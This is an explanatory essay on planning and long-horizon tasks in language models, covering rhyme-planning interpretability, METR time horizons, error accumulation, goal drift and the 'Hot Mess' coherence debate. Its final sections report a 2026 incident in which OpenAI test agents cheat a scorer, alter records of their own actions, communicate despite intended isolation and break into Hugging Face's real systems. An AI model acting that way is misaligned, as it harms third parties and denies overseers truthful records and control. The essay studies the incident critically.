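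*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) supports the breadcrumbs explanation for Gemma 2, a language model from Google. The features the study attributed to pre-caching contributed less to predicting later tokens than features that directly served the next token. So a probe's success at predicting a later word is weak evidence that a language model is planning.

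### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Rhyming couplets provide a better test, because the last word of the second line has to both rhyme with the first line and make sense. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes them. When the first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The model normally ended that line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, it wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they also added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to "green", even though that didn't rhyme.

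The edits changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself, so the model was using the future word to build the line. Two possible endings were active at once, which is suggestive but doesn't show how the model chose between them. Taufeeque and colleagues also point out that explanations of this kind apply only to the prompts studied, whereas their analysis of the Sokoban network's weights applies to every input.

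Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define latent planning by these two effects. An internal representation of a future word must cause the model to write that word, and must also shape the text before it. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an" rather than "a". In the Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, this ability increased with size. The models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead when completing couplets.

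*What's the plan?* (2026) found that edits at the line break could change the rhyme in Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) but not in Llama 3.1 (8 billion), a model of similar size. Gemma has a feature for words that rhyme with "night". This feature is also active at the end of a couplet's first line, but not at the end of the second, where there is no further rhyme to prepare. The matching feature in Llama doesn't respond to the line break in this way.

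*Where's the Plan?* (2026) compared probes at the line break with probes at the first word of the second line. In the Gemma 3 family, the line break's advantage grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. In the Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families, only the largest models showed a clear advantage. These figures measure what information a probe can read, so by themselves they don't show that the models use that information.

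How far ahead a model plans also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) trained models on artificial grammars and on path-finding problems. The computation before the first output mainly concerned the next few tokens in the grammar tasks, but contained much more information about later steps in path-finding. Models may therefore plan only a short way ahead in ordinary prose because most sentences require little planning, not because the network has a fixed limit. These experiments also used models much smaller than the leading systems of late 2026, and since planning grew with model size, it is risky to assume that those systems plan as little.

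### Is one pass long enough?

Millidge doubted that one pass through a language model can do the repetition and branching of a powerful search. Results from the game networks suggest that branching is the lesser problem. The Sokoban network extends many paths at once, so adding another path need not require another layer. The length of a plan is a tighter limit, because each step that depends on the previous one needs further computation. The Sokoban network gets this computation by continuing its plan from one move to the next.

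A language model can't continue in quite the same way. It can use results it computed at earlier tokens, but a result from layer 10 is available to later tokens only from layer 11 onwards. Pre-caching therefore spreads work over many positions, but the longest chain of dependent steps still can't exceed the number of layers.

Writing a token removes this limit, because the token enters the next pass at the first layer. A model with 50 layers that writes 1,000 tokens could in principle compute through 50,000 layers in sequence. But whatever returns to the first layer has to fit into the tokens, and with a vocabulary of 100,000, each token can carry at most about 17 bits. The Sokoban network, by comparison, carries 19,200 numbers from one move to the next. A language model that searches over many passes therefore has to write down enough of its progress to continue. People can inspect this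 text, although it may not reveal everything the model computed.

More time doesn't always help. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the Sokoban network to larger boards and tested it on long zigzag paths. It solved every board up to 15 squares across but none of the wider ones, however much time it had. The 2025 study found that the network could solve a board 40 squares across when the researchers multiplied the strength of its path-extending connections by 1.4. This helped keep longer paths stable, so the network had been failing there because it couldn't hold on to a plan.

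### Planning a text and planning a result

A language model that prepares the rhyme "rabbit" is planning what to write, but it doesn't need a goal involving rabbits or even the reader. Next-token training can produce this ability because human writers choose rhymes in advance, and preparing for their choices improves prediction. The Sokoban network, by contrast, plans where boxes will go, and it was trained with rewards for getting them to targets.

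The difference is less clear when a program carries out what a language model writes. If the model prepares a command several sentences before writing it, it is planning text that will also change the world. An experimenter could test whether a command's effect influences the model's choice by keeping the commands the same but changing what they do. Suppose a user wants to keep a file, and the model is told that on this computer "archive" deletes files and "delete" stores them safely. A model that follows the usual wording will prepare "archive", while one that takes the effects into account will prepare "delete".

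The experimenter could then look inside the model for a representation of what will happen to the file, and change it to see whether the command changes too. Even a positive result wouldn't show whether the goal was the model's own or that of a character it was simulating. The rhyme experiments can't test for this kind of planning, because the only result the model has to produce in a couplet is the text itself. The maze study of GPT-OSS-20B came closer, but its probes didn't show that the model used the information they recovered.

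## Long tasks, in tests and in deployment

Unexpected things happen during a long task, so a system can finish it only if it keeps returning to the same target. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concluded in his 2023 post *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that a system able to complete such tasks will also behave as if it wants something. He was answering people who said that language models had turned out not to want much and asked when those who had predicted "agents" would change their minds.

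### Wanting, judged by behaviour

Soares counts a system as wanting an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever goes on inside it. This definition is close to steering with correction for disturbances. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might reasonably describe it as having a goal if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Soares calls the connection between wanting and succeeding at long tasks almost a tautology, because a system that switches to a new target after each obstacle can't reliably reach the first one.

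Soares adds that the target need not be the one that training rewarded. Evolution favoured people who had many descendants, but the people it produced want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. Pursuing these things used to lead to descendants, but the invention of birth control showed that people had never been aiming for descendants in particular.

Several commenters thought Soares had overstated the connection. A system that is good at working out which action leads to the most X may be equally good at doing so for Y, so the person asking decides what it pursues. That person can also ask again whenever something unexpected happens, so the two could complete a long project together even though the model only answers one question at a time. Another commenter imagined a six-month project in which a human reviewer rates each hour of the model's work by how promising it looks. This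 training would teach the model to do work the reviewer likes, and would do much less to make it pursue the result six months away. Companies complete long projects in a similar way, with employees who may only want to satisfy their managers.

Part of the disagreement is about what "wanting" means. If it means adapting to obstacles, language models with suitable instructions already did it in 2023, and the claim that long tasks and wants go together is true but not alarming. Arguments about the danger of AI depend on a stronger claim, that AI will have wants that people can't set by changing the instructions and can't easily detect. One defender of Soares replied that people can treat these as separate questions, first establishing whether long tasks and wants go together and then asking how visible and controllable the wants are. The objector predicted instead that a system that earns high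 reward in many different situations will tend to want reward, or something that goes with it, and that general competence matters more for this than the length of the tasks.

### The time horizon

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has produced the best-known measurements of how models perform on long tasks. It defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to complete it, and a model's *time horizon* as the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts. The horizon is therefore measured in human working time, so a model with a 12-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for 12 hours.

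METR's original set had 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, all of which a program could score automatically. To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here S(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The table combines figures from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, with two from other reports. METR has revised its tasks and methods over time, so small differences mean little.

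| Model | Released | Horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

Horizons are much shorter if the model has to succeed 80% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the 80% horizon was 15 minutes, a quarter of the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5 it was 27 minutes, less than a tenth of the 50% horizon, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. In the formula, the 80% horizon is h · 4^(−1/β), so these figures imply a β of about 1.0 for the older model and 0.6 for the newer one. Opus 4.5 could do many more long tasks than earlier models without being much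 more dependable on short ones. *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026) objects that a graph based on 50% success doesn't measure reliable performance at all, and that tools such as code interpreters may account for much of the recent improvement.

The highest values are also very uncertain. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. GPT-5's horizon was three hours six months earlier, so the doubling time could be anywhere from six weeks to eight months. In May 2026, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

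METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes, because when failures are few, a single result can multiply the estimated time horizon several times over. Suppose a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks, and the only longer tasks are ten that take eight hours. If it completes six of those ten, the fitted curve gives a horizon of 13 hours. With seven successes the horizon is 30 hours, and with eight it is 280.

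### How errors add up

As noted earlier, 99% accuracy per step gives only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without repair. More generally, if each step succeeds independently with probability p, the number of steps that the system completes with probability s is

H = ln s / ln p

For a success rate of s = 50%, an accuracy of 99% per step allows a task of 69 steps, and 99.9% allows 693. An improvement that is barely noticeable on single questions can therefore let a system complete tasks ten times as long. Correcting mistakes has the same effect. A system with 99% accuracy that notices and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes completes 100 steps in 90% of attempts.

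*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that METR's results fit a model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon is the half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task. The model predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, roughly in line with the measured 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and that the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon.

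Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, that failure in any of them can end the attempt, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. People did better on long tasks than they would with a constant failure rate. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply 6% at 12 hours, but their actual success rate there was above 20%. Perhaps people are better at correcting themselves. But the figures also combine people of different ability, which alone would make the success rate fall more slowly as tasks get longer.

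In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate, after a reanalysis of METR's data with a more flexible curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

where s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k = 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The table compares success rates for systems with the same 50% horizon.

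| Length of task | k = 1 | k = 0.6 (agents) | k = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |

METR's curves compare different tasks, and tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. This variation alone can produce lower values of k, even if agents don't settle into a task or repair their early mistakes. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half. It then completes 72% of one-hour tasks and 25% of ten-hour tasks. Someone who assumed a single constant failure rate would expect, from the one-hour result, only 4% at ten hours. They would wrongly conclude that the failure rate falls during a task, when it is constant in every task.

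*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that no curve of METR's kind, however precisely measured, can rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. Running the same task several times gives more information. If the rate is constant within each task and the runs are independent, the chance of four successes in four runs equals the chance of one success on a task four times as long. The horizon for four successes should therefore be a quarter of the ordinary horizon. Measurements that Zhao cites put it at about 1/2.3 to 1/2.4 of the ordinary horizon, so repeated runs of a task have the same outcome more often than they would under these assumptions.

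Zhao's intervals suggest the same for the five leading models in METR's first data release, but for the second release the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The pattern has three possible explanations. The failure rate may rise as a task goes on, or human working time may be only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model, so that a model nearly always completes one two-hour task and nearly always fails another. Correlated runs could also produce the pattern. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

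### Carrying out a known plan

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, controlled the length of the task. They gave each language model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received a word and added its number to a running total. The model had all the knowledge it needed and didn't have to plan, so the task tested only execution.

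All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have reached that point after 69 turns. Its accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns. Even with an error-free record, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduces their accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more wrong answers, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Models with more than 200 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy when a long record was correct, but wrong answers in the record still made them less accurate.

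Predicting text well can lead to this behavior. Suppose a model initially assigns a 99% probability that the record comes from a careful clerk, who makes an error in 1% of turns, and a 1% probability that it comes from a careless one, who makes an error in 30%. After errors in the first two turns, the probability that the clerk is careless is 90%, and the chance of an error on the next turn has risen from 1.3% to 27%. The model would then do the sums badly because it is predicting the record well.

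The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the answer right rather than to continue the text. The models also don't see their reasoning from earlier turns, and may work on each turn afresh. Removing the earlier turns helped ordinary models too, which supports the second explanation.

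These results are better evidence that models resist earlier errors than that they recover from them, because Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model changes the total by the right amount, even if the total was already wrong. Their test of longer uninterrupted work doesn't isolate recovery either. In that test, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5 corrected no mistakes along the way, it would have needed 99.99% accuracy per addition, but we can't tell from the final totals whether it was that accurate or caught some of its own mistakes.

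The newest time horizons include one of 12 hours, or 720 minutes of human work. To succeed at half of the tasks of that length, an agent that never repaired its mistakes would need a 99.9% chance of getting through each minute. For GPT-4's four-minute horizon, the figure is 84%. Recent agents probably reach such lengths partly by repair, since they can run a program, read the error message and try again, but success rates alone can't establish how much repair contributes.

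### Drifting from the goal

An agent can also carry out every step well but gradually depart from the goal in its original instructions, which is called *goal drift*. For example, a user might tell an agent to reduce a company's emissions, and the agent might first earn money to pay for this. It would be goal drift if the agent kept earning money once it had enough, instead of returning to emissions.

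Arike, Donoway and colleagues' *Technical Report* (2025) on goal drift measured how far agents moved from a neutral baseline after pursuing another goal as a means, or under pressure from their surroundings to pursue a competing goal. The records ran to more than 100,000 tokens. All the agents drifted to some extent, and they drifted more when they had to adapt over a long period under pressure from their surroundings. The researchers found evidence that agents become more prone to pattern-matching as the record grows.

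This resembles self-conditioning, because a record full of profitable trades makes another profitable trade the natural continuation, whatever the first instruction was. By Soares's standard, an agent that drifts this way only weakly wants its original goal, because its recent behaviour can replace that goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a follow-up on how pressure from the context undermines agents' goals, also cites a 2025 simulation of a vending-machine business, in which even capable models sometimes failed catastrophically over more than 20 million tokens.

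### Consistent and inconsistent failure

When a capable system fails at a long task, it may be pursuing the wrong target or it may not be pursuing any target consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which is more common. They ran each model many times on the same question and split its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ from that average. *Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

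Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, on software repairs and on questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 samples per question. On questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions, a larger share of the error came from variance. These questions are usually harder, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but less consistent in their errors.

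Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, consistency stayed level or fell as size increased, though the trend was noisy. Allowing a model more reasoning usually reduced error-incoherence slightly. Averaging several answers reduced it more, because the average of 32 answers has one thirty-second the variance of a single answer. An agent acting in the world can rarely use averaging, because it can't repeat an irreversible action and average the results.

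Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate an optimiser, which is a good test of a predictor that copies a searcher. The optimiser was a simple program that moves downhill in fixed-length steps to the lowest point of a mathematical valley. The valley curved 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another, which made the route awkward. The transformers learned by next-token prediction from positions and the program's next steps, written as digits. The researchers then let the transformers take steps on their own, each starting where the last one ended.

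Larger transformers ended up closer to the lowest point, but with size their bias shrank faster than their variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Error-incoherence rose over the course of a run, until the smaller models went off course and stopped making progress. This fits the earlier point that an imitator's errors can lead it into unfamiliar situations.

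Hägele and colleagues infer from this that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their blog post about the work gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown. They make an exception for badly specified objectives, which they expect to become a larger share of the problem as models get better at pursuing whatever training rewards.

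### What "incoherence" measures

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a reply from 2026, objects that people don't ordinarily use "incoherence" to mean the share of a model's error that comes from variance. Under that definition, a model with tiny errors would count as highly incoherent if most of its error were variance. A rock would count as coherent, as would a broken model that always gives the same answer.

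The arithmetic supports this complaint. In the software tests, each unit test is either passed or failed. If a model passes one with probability q, the error is 1 − q, the squared bias is (1 − q)² and the variance is q(1 − q), so the error-incoherence equals q. A planner in the ring that misses room 3 at random once in a thousand trips would have an error-incoherence of 99.9%, and one that never reaches it would score zero. The first is nearly a perfect agent. (This doesn't explain the effect of task length. Models usually succeed less often on questions that need longer reasoning, which would, if anything, lower the score.)

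The reply also points out that in most of the experiments, errors became more consistent as models got larger, or didn't change. In the valley experiment, the small models' bias came from a lack of ability, which is little evidence of whether a capable system would pursue a wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues argue that systems which optimise a fixed objective are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems. The same is true of systems that write grammatical English, and training produces those easily. AI companies are also trying hard to build systems that keep working toward a goal throughout long tasks.

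The researchers agreed with some of this. They said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would describe their measure more precisely, that they hadn't studied other kinds of coherence, such as how few errors a model makes, and that some of their writing had overstated the implications. They have since changed the term to "error-incoherence", and the blog post now describes the relationship between error-incoherence and model intelligence as inconsistent. The revised paper still concludes that advanced systems are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. Its evidence supports the narrower claim that, on questions with a known right answer, models from the summer of 2025 failed less consistently the longer they worked.

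Another commenter suggested separating two meanings of "coherent". One is that a system's parts work together about as well as they could. The other is that the system can organise many actions towards one result over a long time. Google was perhaps more coherent in the first sense when it had ten employees, but it can carry out far larger projects today. Steering over a long horizon requires only the second kind of coherence.

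### Long tasks in real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can check them. Work inside a company depends on other people, and its goals often change. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, and argues that the tasks AI completes there are much shorter than METR's figures suggest. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly than projected from METR's trend.

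According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also reviewed Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with much uncertainty. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI contributed to research mainly by assisting people rather than by working fully autonomously. So people do much of the steering over the long run, as the commenters on Soares's post had imagined.

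### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had asked them to. OpenAI let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found.

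OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 later joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that Wijk and colleagues call highly persistent, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

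Roughly 30–40% of the test's targets were impossible to reach by the route the instructions required, and agents given those targets looked for ways to cheat. They soon had the answers, but they wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained in a forbidden way. So they spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate, including by altering the records of their own actions. The attack grew out of this work, and seems to have been aimed more at learning how the scorer worked, so that they could deceive it, than at stealing solutions. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, adds that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

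The agents divided up the work, and one of them handed out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work from it, directly or through others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks, or deliberately ended their own attempts, to get information for the rest. Coordination sometimes broke down into conflict. The activity declined sharply when many of the agents, including all the attack's main coordinators that the investigators identified, had reached the end of their runs and the break-in had produced little of use.

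Some of this picture may be exaggerated. The records were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents, mostly copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse them. The investigators often found the analysis unreliable and too often written from the point of view of the agents it described. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information, although Wijk and colleagues say nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it.

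### Steering by whom, and towards what

The incident fits Soares's description closely. Each time the agents met an obstacle, they tried a new way to reach the same result, over several days and in circumstances that nobody had designed. This behaviour is hard to describe briefly without mentioning a goal. It also differs from that of the distracted nuclear plant operator, because hundreds of agents failed in the same direction. Hägele and colleagues would probably count the incident under their exception for badly specified objectives, because the test's scoring gave agents with impossible tasks no honest way to succeed.

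The group, more than any one agent, steered for days. Individual agents came and went, but their shared messages preserved what they had learned and so provided the feedback that a long horizon needs. Conclusions about the group therefore don't necessarily apply to a single copy of the model. The numbers are also weak evidence of how often an agent would behave this way, because most of the agents OpenAI launched never joined the exchange. Of the 533 that were active there during the attack, over 90% quickly took part.

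It is less clear how the agents chose their actions. They wrote down several approaches to cheating the scorer, compared them and assigned each other work on them, a search carried out in text over many passes. But a trained network proposed and judged the approaches, and the investigators studied what the agents wrote and did, not the activity inside the network. An agent that joined late read thousands of messages from others who were already cooperating. It may have worked out that joining would help, or it may have continued the pattern in those messages, as in self-conditioning and goal drift. In their written reasoning, the agents mentioned both the expected usefulness of the research and a general inclination to help their peers.

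It is also unclear whose goal the agents pursued. The instructions allowed only one route, and the agents discussed them at length but pursued a different goal. This counts against the view that users can decide what language-model agents want by choosing the prompt. The goal of getting a passing score explains more of the agents' behavior, and training on outcomes rewards passing scores. But some agents gave up their own chance of passing for the sake of others. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained its agents to cooperate with each other in certain cases, so they may have treated messages from other agents as instructions.

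An experimenter could separate these explanations by changing one condition at a time. If agents with solvable tasks read the same messages and ignored them, the impossible tasks would be the main cause. If agents stopped cheating once the scorer accepted an honest report that a task was impossible, they would have been pursuing the score rather than the break-in itself. If they joined in even when doing so couldn't affect anyone's score, imitation or a trained habit of cooperation would be more likely. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.
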